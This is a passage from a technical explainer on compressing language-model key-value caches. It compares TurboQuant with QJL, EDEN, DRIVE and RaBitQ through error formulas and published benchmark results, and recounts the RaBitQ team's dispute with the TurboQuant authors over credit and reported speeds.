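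The matrix matters because independent random rows overlap. They measure some directions of the residual repeatedly and others hardly at all, whereas perpendicular rows cover every direction equally. Ben-Basat and colleagues give the reconstruction error of QJL as 1.57 times the squared length of the vector, compared with 0.571 for the unbiased version of DRIVE, which takes signs after a rotation. For the 4-bit case with 128 coordinates, these figures imply a random error of 0.021 with independent rows and 0.012 with perpendicular ones, compared with an error of 0.009 for TurboQuant-mse. The three versions ranked in the same order in AMD's test. Some of the harm community developers saw probably came from their choice of matrix, but QJL doesn't beat an ordinary fourth bit even with a better one.

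Values seem a more promising use for an unbiased correction, as D'Alberto argues, because errors in values tend to cancel across tokens if those errors are independent and average 0. But in AMD's tests, accuracy fell to between 31 and 41 percent when Chakrabarti and colleagues reduced values to 2 bits and applied QJL to them. They attribute the drop to residuals that consisted mostly of quantization noise.

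D'Alberto also simulated attention with three kinds of artificial keys. At equal storage, plain quantization preserved the attention weights better than quantization with the one-bit correction for all three kinds at 2, 8 and 128 coordinates. At 1,024 coordinates, the correction did better for keys whose lengths varied widely.

His results for another set of keys, with many extreme coordinates, are harder to interpret. The correction preserved the weights better than the plain method at 2, 3, 5 and 7 bits and worse at 4 and 6, although he describes it as worse at every bit-width. The theory doesn't explain this alternation. At 2 bits, the plain method's average directional error (1 minus the cosine between a key and its reconstruction) was about 0.16, while a correct Lloyd–Max quantizer should achieve about 0.06. The plain quantizer in these simulations may therefore have a fault, so the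 cases where it did worse than the correction are weak evidence for QJL.

In *AXELRAM*, a design for a memory chip that computes attention scores from stored indices, Nishida (2026) also reports that QJL is harmful at 3 bits or fewer. He gives the same argument about softmax but publishes no scores with QJL for comparison.

### Where an unbiased estimate is still useful

Zandieh and colleagues call an unbiased estimate essential for nearest-neighbour search, in which a database returns the stored vectors most similar to a query. For a simple ranking by inner product this is too strong, because shrinking every result by the same percentage leaves the order unchanged. The size of the inner product does matter when a search keeps only results above a fixed threshold, or compares compressed vectors with uncompressed ones. It also matters for ranking by distance. The squared distance between *q*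 and *x* is

$$\lVert q-x\rVert^2 = \lVert q\rVert^2+\lVert x\rVert^2-2\langle q,x\rangle$$

If the lengths are exact but the inner products are too small, the database overestimates the distance to vectors that point towards the query. When stored vectors differ in length, this can change their ranking. The correction also suits search because embeddings often have more than a thousand coordinates, and the best matches have large inner products, for which the bias is greatest.

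The other plausible use for the correction is at very low bit-widths. At 1 bit, inner products shrink by 36 percent, and even in a 128-coordinate head the correction can reduce the squared error for keys that align well with the query. Those keys often receive the most attention. But the correction would also increase the random error for all the other keys, so only tests on real models can show whether it improves attention.

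Researchers are still developing QJL as a standalone way to store keys. *Fast Quantized Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms* (2026) replaces the full random matrix with combinations of Hadamard transforms, random signs and scalings. One of its two versions adds fresh random noise to each key's projections before taking their signs, and the other randomly shuffles coordinates. Both apply the sign step to the whole key, without TurboQuant's first stage, and rely on other methods to compress the values.

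*TurboESM* (2026), which compresses the cache of protein language models, uses a correction that it calls QJL but that works like an extra bit of ordinary quantization. It stores the sign of each coordinate's residual directly, with no random projection, and multiplies it by an average error size measured in advance for each head. Removing this correction lowered the cosine similarity by 0.01 to 0.02, but because the method differs, this is weak evidence about QJL itself.

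EDEN and RaBitQ, earlier methods built on the same rotation, remove the bias by rescaling the reconstruction, so correcting it doesn't require a whole bit per coordinate.

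## EDEN and RaBitQ, earlier methods built on the same rotation

EDEN (2022) rotates a vector and rounds its coordinates to the same fixed centroids as TurboQuant-mse. It also stores a scale, *S*, and multiplies the reconstruction by it. TurboQuant-mse is the special case in which *S* always equals 1. RaBitQ (2024) also rotates vectors and rescales their reconstructions, but it rounds to evenly spaced values. In April 2026, researchers from the EDEN and RaBitQ groups published comparisons with TurboQuant, and each group found its own method more accurate in most or all of its tests.

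### Compressing gradients with DRIVE and EDEN

EDEN extends *DRIVE* (Vargaftik, Ben-Basat and colleagues, 2021), a one-bit method that the same researchers developed for training one model on many machines. Each machine uses its own data to compute a gradient, a vector of proposed adjustments to the model's parameters. A server collects and averages the gradients. Each gradient has one coordinate for each parameter, so compressing it saves a lot of network traffic.

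Averaging makes an unbiased method valuable. If 100 machines send gradients with independent errors that average 0, the squared error of the mean is a hundredth of a single machine's, but averaging doesn't shrink a bias in this way.

In DRIVE, the sender and the receiver generate the same random rotation from a shared seed, so they don't need to transmit the matrix. The sender rotates the vector and transmits *S* and the sign of each coordinate. The receiver multiplies the signs by *S* and reverses the rotation. EDEN allows any bit-width by replacing the signs with indices into a Lloyd–Max codebook for the normal distribution. TurboQuant uses the same centroids, divided by √*d*. As Ben-Basat and colleagues point out, the supplement to the DRIVE paper also derives the Beta distribution of the rotated coordinates. Intel's OpenFL, a program for federated learning, has included EDEN since 2022.

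### Choosing the scale

Let *y* be a rotated vector of length 1 and *ỹ* the list of centroids that replace its coordinates. EDEN offers two scales:

$$S_{\text{least error}} = \frac{\langle y,\tilde y\rangle}{\lVert\tilde y\rVert^2}, \qquad S_{\text{unbiased}} = \frac{1}{\langle y,\tilde y\rangle}$$

The least-error scale moves the reconstruction to the point closest to *y* on the line through *ỹ*. The unbiased scale makes the vector's inner product with its reconstruction exactly 1. The error is then perpendicular to the vector, and the random rotation makes every perpendicular direction equally likely, so the error's inner product with any query averages 0.

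In the earlier four-coordinate example, *y* was (0.7, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1) and *ỹ* was (0.755, 0.226, 0.755, 0.226). Their inner product is 1.103, and the squared length of *ỹ* is 1.243. The least-error scale is 1.103/1.243, or 0.887, and the unbiased scale is 1/1.103, or 0.907.

| Scale | *S* | Squared error | Estimate of the inner product (true value 1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TurboQuant-mse | 1 | 0.038 | 1.51 |
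| EDEN, least error | 0.887 | 0.022 | 1.34 |
| vLLM's norm correction | 0.897 | 0.022 | 1.35 |
| EDEN, unbiased | 0.907 | 0.023 | 1.37 |

*The vector (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) at 2 bits per coordinate, with the query (1, 1, 0, 0).*

The scale takes no extra storage, because TurboQuant already stores each vector's length and a computer can multiply that length by the scale in advance.

The gain is much smaller for vectors of a realistic size. A centroid vector with only four coordinates can easily be too long or too short, but with 128 the random deviations mostly cancel out, so the least-error scale is close to 1 for every vector. Ben-Basat and colleagues found that using the least-error scale at that size reduced the MSE by 0.13 percent at 1 bit, 0.68 percent at 2 bits, 1.48 percent at 3 bits and 2.25 percent at 4 bits. Even the largest of these reductions is equivalent to less than 0.02 bits of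 storage per coordinate. Fixing *S* at 1 therefore adds very little error when TurboQuant-mse reconstructs keys and values.

vLLM's norm correction, the option that gives the centroid vector a length of 1, amounts to another choice of *S*. Write *c* for the cosine of the angle between *y* and *ỹ*. The least-error scale gives the reconstruction a length of *c*, norm correction a length of 1 and the unbiased scale a length of 1/*c*. Norm correction is thus the geometric mean of EDEN's two scales, which is why it removes only about half of the bias.

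Norm correction doesn't always reduce the squared error. The measured gains and the formula for *c* together suggest that, with 128 coordinates, it lowers the MSE of TurboQuant-mse by about 2 percent at 4 bits and 0.6 percent at 3 bits. At 2 bits it raises the MSE by about 2 percent, and at 1 bit by about 11 percent, because it makes the reconstruction longer than the length that minimizes the error.

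### Why one unbiased scale beats TurboQuant-prod

For inner products, the choice of scale matters far more. The cosine *c* approaches √(1 − MSE) as the number of coordinates grows. A reconstruction with the unbiased scale has a length of 1/*c*, and its component along the original vector is exactly 1. By Pythagoras, its squared error is

$$\frac{1}{c^2}-1 \approx \frac{D_{\text{mse}}}{1-D_{\text{mse}}}$$

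For TurboQuant-prod, the corresponding error is π/2 times the MSE at one bit less, because the last bit goes to QJL.

| Bits | TurboQuant-prod | EDEN, unbiased | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.57 | 0.571 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.133 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.036 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 0.054 | 0.0096 | 5.7 |

*Squared error of the unbiased reconstruction for vectors of length 1 with many coordinates.*

EDEN at 1 bit has the same error as TurboQuant-prod at 2 bits, and from 2 bits upward, EDEN is more accurate than TurboQuant-prod with one more bit. EDEN's error with *b* bits is the MSE divided by 1 − MSE, while TurboQuant-prod's error with *b* + 1 bits is the same MSE multiplied by 1.57. EDEN's factor, 1/(1 − MSE), is also 1.57 at 1 bit but falls to 1.13 at 2 bits.

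Part of the difference comes from QJL's random matrix. Ben-Basat and colleagues suggest using DRIVE for the residual instead. At 3 bits, this would reduce TurboQuant-prod's error from 0.18 to 0.067, which is still almost twice EDEN's. Most of the remaining difference comes from splitting the bits between two stages, since using all of them for one finer codebook reduces the error more than using some of them to correct a coarser one.

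At 3 bits, EDEN's unbiased scale removes TurboQuant-mse's 3.5 percent shrinkage with hardly any additional noise. For 128 coordinates, the estimated inner product with a perpendicular query of length 1 has a standard deviation of 0.016 with TurboQuant-mse, 0.017 with EDEN's unbiased scale and 0.038 with TurboQuant-prod. At any bit-width from 1 to 4, EDEN's unbiased scale gives a smaller squared error than TurboQuant-mse whenever the cosine between query and key exceeds about 0.13. TurboQuant-prod needs a higher cosine to improve on TurboQuant-mse.

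EDEN has another advantage in real caches, which use one rotation for all keys. Under any single rotation, including a Hadamard transform, the inner product of a key with its EDEN reconstruction is exact, so a query that points almost directly at a key gets a nearly exact score. With QJL, the inner product of a key with its reconstruction is correct only on average over random matrices.

Ben-Basat and colleagues checked the formulas on synthetic vectors with up to 4,096 coordinates. They also repeated the TurboQuant researchers' tests on text embeddings, using those researchers' code. EDEN's unbiased version estimated inner products more accurately than either version of TurboQuant, and it found more of the true nearest neighbours than TurboQuant-prod at 2 and 4 bits. Ben-Basat's team expects running times to be similar but didn't measure them. Their published results don't include tests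 on a language model's cache, so the evidence for using EDEN's unbiased scale in attention comes from the formulas and search experiments.

### How RaBitQ works

Jianyang Gao and Cheng Long of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore developed RaBitQ for nearest-neighbour search. They submitted the one-bit version to a database conference in October 2023 and posted it online in May 2024. A multi-bit version followed in September 2024.

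RaBitQ normalises and rotates a vector, as TurboQuant does. It then multiplies the vector by a factor *t* and rounds each coordinate to the nearest value on an evenly spaced grid. At 2 bits, the grid is −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The original multi-bit version tries every value of *t* that would lead to a different set of indices and keeps the one whose rounded vector is closest in direction to the unrounded vector. A faster version uses one *t* for all vectors, computed in advance from random points on the sphere.

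For the rotated vector (0.7, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1), any *t* between 1.43 and 10 gives the grid points (1.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5). A smaller *t* rounds all four coordinates to 0.5, and a larger one rounds them all to 1.5. Both results are further from the original vector's direction, so RaBitQ stores the indices 3, 2, 3 and 2, the same as TurboQuant.

RaBitQ then stores a correction factor. With *x* for the rotated vector and *x̂* for its grid points, the factor for inner products is

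$$\frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\lVert\hat x\rVert\,\cos(x,\hat x)}$$

This equals ‖*x*‖² divided by the inner product of *x* and *x̂*, which is EDEN's unbiased scale for a vector of any length. In the example, the scale is 1/2.2, or 0.455. The rotated query (1, 0, 1, 0) has an inner product of 3 with the grid points, so the estimate is 1.36, close to the true 1.4. To reconstruct vectors with the least error, RaBitQ multiplies by the cosine instead of dividing by it, which corresponds to EDEN's other scale. At 1 bit, both methods keep only signs, so they produce the same reconstruction from the same rotation.

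At higher bit-widths, EDEN uses the Lloyd–Max codebook, while RaBitQ uses evenly spaced values. For normally distributed numbers, the best evenly spaced values have an error of 0.119 at 2 bits, 0.037 at 3 bits and 0.0115 at 4 bits. Compared with the Lloyd–Max codebook, even spacing raises RaBitQ's error by about 1 percent at 2 bits and 21 percent at 4 bits if it uses one *t* for all vectors. Choosing *t* separately for each vector removes some of this extra error. The increase is small compared with the fivefold difference between TurboQuant-prod and either method with an unbiased scale.

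In return, the even grid makes a compressed vector easier to use. The grid points are the stored indices minus a constant, so the computer can multiply the query by the indices directly:

$$\langle \hat x, q\rangle = \langle x_u, q\rangle - \frac{2^b-1}{2}\sum_i q_i$$

Here *x<sub>u</sub>* is the list of indices. In the example, the indices give 6, and subtracting the constant's contribution, 1.5 × 2 = 3, leaves 3. The computer calculates the sum of the query's coordinates once, reuses it for every stored vector, and never looks up a centroid.

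A search can also read the codes in stages, computing a rough inner product from the leading bit of each index and reading the other bits only for vectors that look promising. Google has since built a two-level code for search on top of TurboQuant. *GINGER* (Mirrokni, 2026) describes a library whose Nested TurboQuant uses low precision to move through a graph of stored vectors and high precision to rank the candidates. It comes close to the precision of uncompressed vectors with 2.6 times less memory.

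### Limits on large errors

RaBitQ and TurboQuant-prod are both unbiased, but they have different error guarantees. The theorem for TurboQuant-prod bounds the variance, which is the average squared error, while RaBitQ's bounds the probability δ that the error exceeds a chosen size ε.

Rare large errors matter in a long context. If one key in 100,000 has an error large enough to disrupt attention, a cache of 100,000 tokens contains about one such key for each query and head.

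Alon and Klartag proved in 2017 how many bits per coordinate any method needs to keep this probability below δ. For a wide range of settings, the answer is

$$b = \Theta\left(\log\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{d\,\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". RaBitQ matches this rate. The double logarithm means that extra safety costs very little. Reducing δ from one in a hundred to one in a million triples log(1/δ). If every extra bit cuts the squared error by a factor of 4, that takes only 0.8 more bits per coordinate.

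A variance also limits large errors, because by Chebyshev's inequality the probability of an error above ε is at most the variance divided by ε². Making this probability, δ, 10,000 times smaller for the same ε then requires a variance 10,000 times smaller, which takes 6.6 more bits per coordinate. Gao and colleagues describe this dependence on δ as exponentially worse than RaBitQ's.

The comparison is between proven guarantees, and large errors in TurboQuant-prod are very likely rarer than Chebyshev's inequality guarantees. QJL's estimate is an average of *d* independent terms whose tails are no heavier than a bell curve's, and large errors in such averages are exponentially rare. RaBitQ's theorem leaves the constant unspecified, while TurboQuant's gives an explicit number at every bit-width, which is more useful to an engineer choosing between 3 and 4 bits.

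### Timing and search results

Gao, the first author of the RaBitQ papers, made his objections public in March 2026, after Google publicised TurboQuant. In *TurboQuant and RaBitQ*, he complained that the TurboQuant paper didn't mention RaBitQ's rotation, called RaBitQ's theory "suboptimal" without giving an argument, and tested RaBitQ's speed under unfair conditions.

The speed comparison is the easiest to check. Zandieh and colleagues reported that quantizing 100,000 vectors of 3,072 coordinates at 4 bits took RaBitQ 3,957 seconds and TurboQuant 0.0021 seconds. Their paper says that RaBitQ ran on a CPU because it had no version that could use a GPU. It doesn't say that they limited RaBitQ to one processor core, or that they ran their own Python translation instead of the RaBitQ researchers' published C++ program. The second author, Majid Daliri, confirmed the single core in an email to Gao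 in May 2025 and said that it explained why RaBitQ was so slow.

Gao and colleagues repeated the test in April 2026 with both methods on an A100 GPU. RaBitQ was 1.2 times as fast as TurboQuant with 200 coordinates and 1.8 times as fast with 1,536 or 3,072. When an optimised version of RaBitQ ran on an ordinary multi-core server, its time and TurboQuant's time on the GPU differed by less than a factor of ten. A GPU version of RaBitQ, which appeared after the TurboQuant paper, is now part of cuVS, NVIDIA's library for vector search. Shi, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *GPU-Native Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search with IVF-RaBitQ* that it answers over 4.5 times as many queries per second as a comparable index based on product quantization.

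Gao and colleagues also could not reproduce TurboQuant's own published times. With the released code and the same kind of GPU, they measured times up to about 100 times longer. A rough calculation also suggests that the published times are too short. Multiplying 100,000 vectors by a 3,072 × 3,072 rotation matrix takes 1.9 trillion operations. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the rotation alone needs about 6 milliseconds, almost three times the published total. Either Zandieh and colleagues timed a faster rotation than the one in their algorithm, or their measurement did not include all of the work.

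With the corrected times, TurboQuant is still much faster than product quantization, which took 494 seconds in the original test. Even at 100 times the published figure, TurboQuant would need only about a fifth of a second. The corrected times still support the claim that it can compress vectors as they arrive, but not the claimed advantage over RaBitQ.

In the search tests, Gao and colleagues compressed 100,000 vectors from each of three datasets and counted how often the true best match was among the top *k* results, for *k* from 1 to 64. They repeated every test ten times with new random rotations. RaBitQ found the best match more often than either version of TurboQuant on all three datasets, at both 2 and 4 bits. Its lead was largest at 2 bits and for small *k*. The TurboQuant paper reports lower scores for RaBitQ than these tests found, and the difference is too large to be explained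 by the variation between the ten runs.

TurboQuant-mse also beat TurboQuant-prod in every search setting, which fits the earlier point that equal shrinkage leaves a ranking unchanged. The TurboQuant paper doesn't say which version produced its own search results.

In direct estimates of inner products, RaBitQ had smaller typical and maximum errors than TurboQuant-prod at every bit-width above 1. At 1 bit the two were about equal, although the formulas predict a smaller error for RaBitQ there too. A version of QJL with perpendicular rows would explain the near tie, because that version has the same error as DRIVE. In a language model's cache, RaBitQ did better than TurboQuant-mse at 2.5 bits and about equally well at 3.5.

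Several of the researchers who ran these tests helped develop RaBitQ, so they have an interest in the outcome. But they published their code, and the accuracy results agree with the formulas.

### Who deserves the credit

The dispute over credit began before TurboQuant became famous. According to Gao, Daliri asked the RaBitQ team in January 2025 for help debugging the Python translation, so the TurboQuant team knew how RaBitQ worked. The TurboQuant paper that appeared in April nevertheless describes RaBitQ as a form of product quantization that projects a grid onto a sphere, and doesn't mention the rotation. A reviewer for ICLR noticed the similarity and asked for a fuller discussion. The final version moved the description of RaBitQ to an appendix.

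Gao reports raising the errors with Daliri in May 2025 and with the conference's programme chairs in November 2025. In March 2026, Gao wrote to all four TurboQuant researchers and filed a formal complaint with the conference. By Gao's account, Amir Zandieh promised to correct the statements about the theory and test conditions, but only after the conference, and declined to discuss the similarity between the methods. The researchers replied that random rotation had become a standard technique and that they couldn't cite every method that uses it.

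Daliri also replied on OpenReview, the site where ICLR publishes its reviews. According to Machine Heart's *TurboQuant’s Alleged Misconduct*, Daliri wrote that TurboQuant doesn't build on RaBitQ, and cited earlier papers that rotate vectors, including QuaRot. The reply is reasonable on this narrow point, since several groups were using random rotations before RaBitQ appeared. But it doesn't explain why the TurboQuant paper left out the rotation when it described RaBitQ, a direct competitor.

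On the theory, Daliri conceded that RaBitQ's guarantee is optimal after finding a strict bound in the appendix of the RaBitQ paper. He promised to revise the TurboQuant paper. The original criticism concerned the unspecified constant in RaBitQ's main theorem. Such a constant matters because a constant factor in the number of bits becomes an exponent in the error. If a method needed twice as many bits as the optimum, for example, each bit would cut its squared error by a factor of 2 instead of 4.

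Daliri said speed was secondary to TurboQuant's contribution, which concerns the trade-off between compression and accuracy. The theorems do concern that trade-off, but the paper's abstract also advertises an indexing time of "virtually zero". According to Machine Heart, Daliri also accused the critics of objecting only after TurboQuant had attracted attention, but the dates Gao gives contradict this.

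According to the same summary, Daliri says TurboQuant's real innovation is the exact distribution of the rotated coordinates and the optimal quantizer that follows from it. This answers Gao, because RaBitQ uses an evenly spaced grid. But it makes TurboQuant more vulnerable to the claims of EDEN's developers, because DRIVE derived that distribution in 2021 and EDEN published the matching codebooks in 2022.

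DRIVE and EDEN are also older than RaBitQ, which weakens Gao's claim that RaBitQ was the first work in its setting to combine random rotation with vector quantization and prove optimal guarantees. DRIVE had already combined rotation with one-bit quantization and the same unbiased scale, though it was designed for averaging gradients and lacked RaBitQ's limit on large errors. Ben-Basat and colleagues told the RaBitQ researchers about this earlier work, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge it in a footnote to their comparison. The overlap Ben-Basat and colleagues describe covers TurboQuant's rotation, codebook and error analysis, but not its lower bounds or its tests on language-model caches.

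## How much accuracy is lost

At 4 bits per number, TurboQuant reduces a language model's accuracy only slightly in most published tests. At 3 bits or fewer, the loss depends on the task. Google's researchers measured an average loss of less than one point on tests with short answers. In vLLM's study, accuracy fell by about 20 points on mathematics and programming problems that take a model thousands of tokens to solve.

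### Google's retrieval test

Zandieh and colleagues first tested whether a model with a compressed cache can still answer a question about one sentence hidden in a long document, a test known as needle in a haystack. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with documents of 4,000 to 104,000 tokens, and allowed each compression method a quarter of the full cache's memory.

Of TurboQuant's four competitors, KIVI and PolarQuant also quantize the cache, while SnapKV and PyramidKV delete tokens from it. SnapKV and PyramidKV measure how much attention each earlier token receives from the last few queries of the prompt, and keep the keys and values of the tokens that receive the most. SnapKV keeps the same number of tokens in every layer, while PyramidKV keeps more in the early layers than in the later ones. If the hidden sentence receives little attention from those queries, its keys and values are deleted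 and the model can't recover them.

Paper Notes, a website that summarizes conference papers, lists the average scores as 0.997 for both the full cache and TurboQuant, 0.995 for PolarQuant, 0.981 for KIVI, 0.895 for PyramidKV and 0.858 for SnapKV. Deleting tokens, as PyramidKV and SnapKV do, lowered the score more than quantizing them did. The three quantizers scored within 0.016 of each other.

The paper describes its needle test as compression by a factor of 4 or slightly more, which leaves about 4 of the original 16 bits per number. At 4 bits, TurboQuant-mse's squared error is less than 1 percent of a key's squared length, so the test is good evidence for 4 bits but not for fewer. In Google's blog post, Zandieh and Mirrokni instead describe perfect needle results with at least 6 times less memory, which would leave at most 2.7 bits per number.

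### Google's LongBench results

The paper's other test of language models used LongBench-E, a set of 13 tasks with similar numbers of short, medium and long texts. The model answers questions about one or several documents, writes summaries, imitates examples in the prompt, completes code and does artificial tasks such as finding a given passage.

| Type of task | Full cache, 16 bits | KIVI, 5 bits | PolarQuant, 3.9 bits | TurboQuant, 3.5 bits | KIVI, 3 bits | TurboQuant, 2.5 bits | TurboQuant, 2.5 bits, ICLR version |
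|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One document | 45.29 | 45.04 | 45.18 | 45.01 | 43.38 | 44.16 | 44.88 |
| Several documents | 45.16 | 45.70 | 44.48 | 45.31 | 37.99 | 44.96 | 44.01 |
| Summaries | 26.55 | 26.47 | 26.23 | 26.00 | 27.16 | 24.80 | 26.75 |
| Examples | 68.38 | 68.57 | 68.25 | 68.63 | 68.38 | 68.01 | 68.39 |
| Artificial | 59.54 | 59.55 | 60.07 | 59.95 | 59.50 | 59.65 | 59.07 |
| Code | 46.28 | 46.41 | 45.24 | 46.17 | 44.68 | 45.76 | 46.03 |
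| Average | 50.06 | 50.16 | 49.78 | 50.06 | 48.50 | 49.44 | 49.74 |

*Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on LongBench-E. The last row averages all 13 tasks.*

TurboQuant at 3.5 bits has the same average score as the full cache, but this is partly luck, since it scores 0.55 points lower on summaries and 0.41 points higher on artificial tasks. KIVI at 5 bits scores 0.1 points above the full cache, which is probably chance too. The table gives no margins of error, so differences of this size mean little.

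At these higher bit-widths, TurboQuant needs 1.5 fewer bits than KIVI for about the same accuracy. At lower bit-widths it is also more accurate, scoring 0.94 points higher at 2.5 bits than KIVI does at 3. That lead comes entirely from the two tasks with several documents, where KIVI loses 7 points. On the other 11 tasks, KIVI averages 50.4 and TurboQuant 50.3.

The ICLR version of the paper has new 2.5-bit results, which reduce TurboQuant's loss from 0.62 points to 0.32. With these scores, TurboQuant also leads KIVI on the other 11 tasks, by 0.4 points. The scores for 3.5-bit TurboQuant, the full cache, PolarQuant and 3-bit KIVI didn't change. Vadim Nicolai, a software engineer, writes in the blog post *TurboQuant: 3-Bit KV Caches with Zero Accuracy Loss* that the changes came without an explanation.

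In the ICLR abstract, Zandieh and colleagues repeat their original claim of no loss at 3.5 bits. The paper has no 3-bit results for language models to support the blog post's claim of lossless compression at 3 bits. The post also lists ZeroSCROLLS, RULER and L-Eval, three benchmarks that the paper doesn't report.

For the paper's second model, listed as Ministral-7B-Instruct, the average score fell from 49.89 to 49.62 at 2.5 bits. Gao and colleagues could find no public model of that name.

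### The rerun by RaBitQ's developers

Gao and colleagues tried to repeat both tests in April 2026 and found that the released TurboQuant code didn't run. It required an unpublished package of GPU routines, and it never created the quantizer for values. An early return also kept the program from reaching the code that compresses generated tokens, although the TurboQuant paper presents compressing these tokens as an advantage over KIVI and PolarQuant. Zandieh and colleagues may have used different code for their published results.

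Gao and colleagues repaired the code and built a common framework for TurboQuant and RaBitQ, with the same buffers and treatment of outlier channels. They chose TurboQuant-mse because the TurboQuant paper doesn't specify which version Google's researchers used for the cache, and developers had found that QJL harmed attention. They stored keys at 2.5 or 3.5 bits and values at 2 bits. If Google's researchers gave values as many bits as keys, this test was harder than theirs, especially at 3.5 bits.

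The needle test combined 15 text lengths from 4,000 to 104,000 tokens with 10 positions for the hidden sentence. The original test uses another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to grade the answers, but the model's grades for the same answer varied. Gao and colleagues instead measured the fraction of the expected words that appeared in each answer.

| Cache | Needle test | LongBench-E |
|---|---|---|
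| Full | 0.987 | 50.39 |
| RaBitQ, 3.5-bit keys | 0.977 | Close to the full cache |
| TurboQuant-mse, 3.5-bit keys | 0.962 | Close to the full cache |
| RaBitQ, 2.5-bit keys | 0.951 | 48.64 |
| TurboQuant-mse, 2.5-bit keys | 0.709 | 47.78 |

*Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 2-bit values.*

At 3.5 bits, these results roughly agree with Google's. At 2.5 bits, TurboQuant lost 2.6 points on LongBench-E, about four times the loss in the original paper. On the needle test, it scored below 0.8 in 86 of the 150 cases. Its average was 0.898 for texts of up to 32,000 tokens and 0.615 for longer ones. RaBitQ also scored higher on Ministral-8B, averaging 52.60 on LongBench-E compared with TurboQuant's 51.80.

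Gao and colleagues attribute the failures to where TurboQuant places its centroids. This explanation is doubtful because the Lloyd–Max codebook and RaBitQ's even grid have almost the same squared error at 2 bits. A more likely cause is the bias of TurboQuant-mse, which shrinks inner products by 12 percent at 2 bits. RaBitQ's scale removes this shrinkage.

Such a bias would do more harm in longer texts. In the earlier example, one token scored 12 points above 100,000 others and got 62 percent of the attention weight. Shrinking all scores by 12 percent would reduce that to 28 percent. With only 8,000 other tokens, the same shrinkage would reduce the weight from 95 percent to 83 percent. The actual shrinkage was probably smaller, because the outlier channels had 3 bits. Running the same test with EDEN's unbiased scale would show how much of the loss comes from bias.

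### How vLLM's version differs from the paper's

Most later tests use the version of TurboQuant in vLLM, which differs from the paper's in several ways:

| | Paper | vLLM |
|---|---|---|
| One-bit correction (QJL) | In TurboQuant-prod only | None |
| Outlier channels | Extra bits | Same bits as other channels |
| Rotation | Random matrix | Hadamard transform without random signs |
| Values | No separate method | No rotation, ordinary round-to-nearest |
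| Length of reconstructed keys | Slightly too short on average | Corrected in the 3-bit and 4-bit versions |
| Layers | No mention of exceptions | First two and last two left uncompressed |

The uncompressed layers make vLLM's version more accurate and less compact. Chakrabarti and colleagues at AMD also leave boundary layers uncompressed. In Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's 3-bit version needs an average of 3.19 bits per number in the layers that it compresses, including the stored lengths, scales and offsets. Four of the 32 layers stay at 16 bits, so the average for the whole cache is

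$$\frac{28\times 3.19 + 4\times 16}{32} = 4.8$$

The exception matters less in a deeper model. With the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B, the average is 3.8 bits.

The lack of an outlier split has the opposite effect. Suppose again that a key's 32 outlier channels hold 90 percent of its squared length. Giving those channels 4 bits and the others 3, as Gao and colleagues did for their 3.5-bit keys, produces a squared error of about 0.012. vLLM's uniform 3 bits produce an error of 0.0345, and its uniform 4 bits produce 0.0095. For a model with such strong outliers, the paper's 3.5-bit version would be closer in accuracy to vLLM's 4-bit version than to its 3-bit version. A poor score for vLLM's 3-bit keys therefore doesn't refute the paper's claim about 3.5 bits. It is more relevant to the blog post's claim about 3 bits, although the post doesn't say whether Google's 3-bit version treats outliers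 separately.

### vLLM's tests on larger models

Eldar Kurtić, Michael Goin and Alexandre Marques of the software company Red Hat ran vLLM's study in May 2026. They noted that most earlier results came from small models and short contexts, which are easy tests for a compressed cache. They compared TurboQuant with an uncompressed BF16 cache and an FP8 cache on four models, ranging from 30 billion to more than 200 billion parameters.

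The study tested retrieval with MRCR, a benchmark from OpenAI. The model reads a long conversation that contains several similar requests and must reproduce the answer to one of them. This is harder than finding a single out-of-place sentence, because the wrong answers closely resemble the right one. The study combines the scores at different context lengths into one figure, the area under the curve.

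| Cache | Bits for keys | Bits for values | Retrieval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 16 | 45.8 |
| FP8 | 8 | 8 | 43.1 |
| TurboQuant | 8 | 4 | 43.0 |
| TurboQuant | 4 | 4 | 42.3 |
| TurboQuant | 3 | 4 | 33.5 |
| TurboQuant | 3 | 3 | 31.2 |

*Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct on MRCR, with contexts of up to 256,000 tokens.*

The differences between BF16, FP8 and TurboQuant with 8-bit keys were within the variation between runs. With 3-bit keys, the model's score fell by more than a quarter, mainly because of losses in contexts of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. Going from 4 bits to 3 lowered the score by 8.8 points for keys but only 2.3 for values. This agrees with the theory that errors in keys do more harm than errors in values.

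The tests of Llama-3.3-70B stopped at 64,000 tokens because the model scored below 10 percent at 128,000 even without compression. TurboQuant scored about 52 percent with 4-bit or 8-bit keys, 50.3 percent with 3-bit keys and values, and 48.6 percent with 3-bit keys and 4-bit values. Giving the values an extra bit shouldn't lower the score, so differences of a point or two here are probably due to chance. At 64,000 tokens, however, the versions with 3-bit keys lost up to 8 points.

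To test long answers, the researchers used AIME25 and MATH500 (mathematics problems), GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). They ran each test 5 or 10 times with the random sampling that the models' developers recommend.

Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before it answers, kept more than 98 percent of its average score with FP8 or with 8-bit keys, and 96 percent with 4-bit keys and values. With 3-bit keys, it lost about 20 points on the hardest tests, AIME25 and LiveCodeBench, and about 4 points on the easier MATH500. MiniMax-M2.7, the largest model, was more robust but still lost up to about 8 points with 3-bit keys.

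The study concludes that the 4-bit version loses 1 to 4 points on most benchmarks and that users should avoid the versions with 3-bit keys unless they test them thoroughly. It also found that every version of TurboQuant was slower than FP8.

### Tests on smaller models

Lorenz Muller, Philippe Bich and others at Huawei tested vLLM's 3-bit version on smaller models in June 2026. Their paper, *KVarN*, also proposes a 2-bit method, which rotates the keys and values with a Hadamard transform and then adjusts their scale across both channels and blocks of tokens.

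| Cache | Bits, including overhead | AIME24, Qwen3-4B | AIME24, Phi-4 | MATH500, Qwen3-4B | MATH500, Phi-4 | HumanEval, Qwen3-4B | HumanEval, Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
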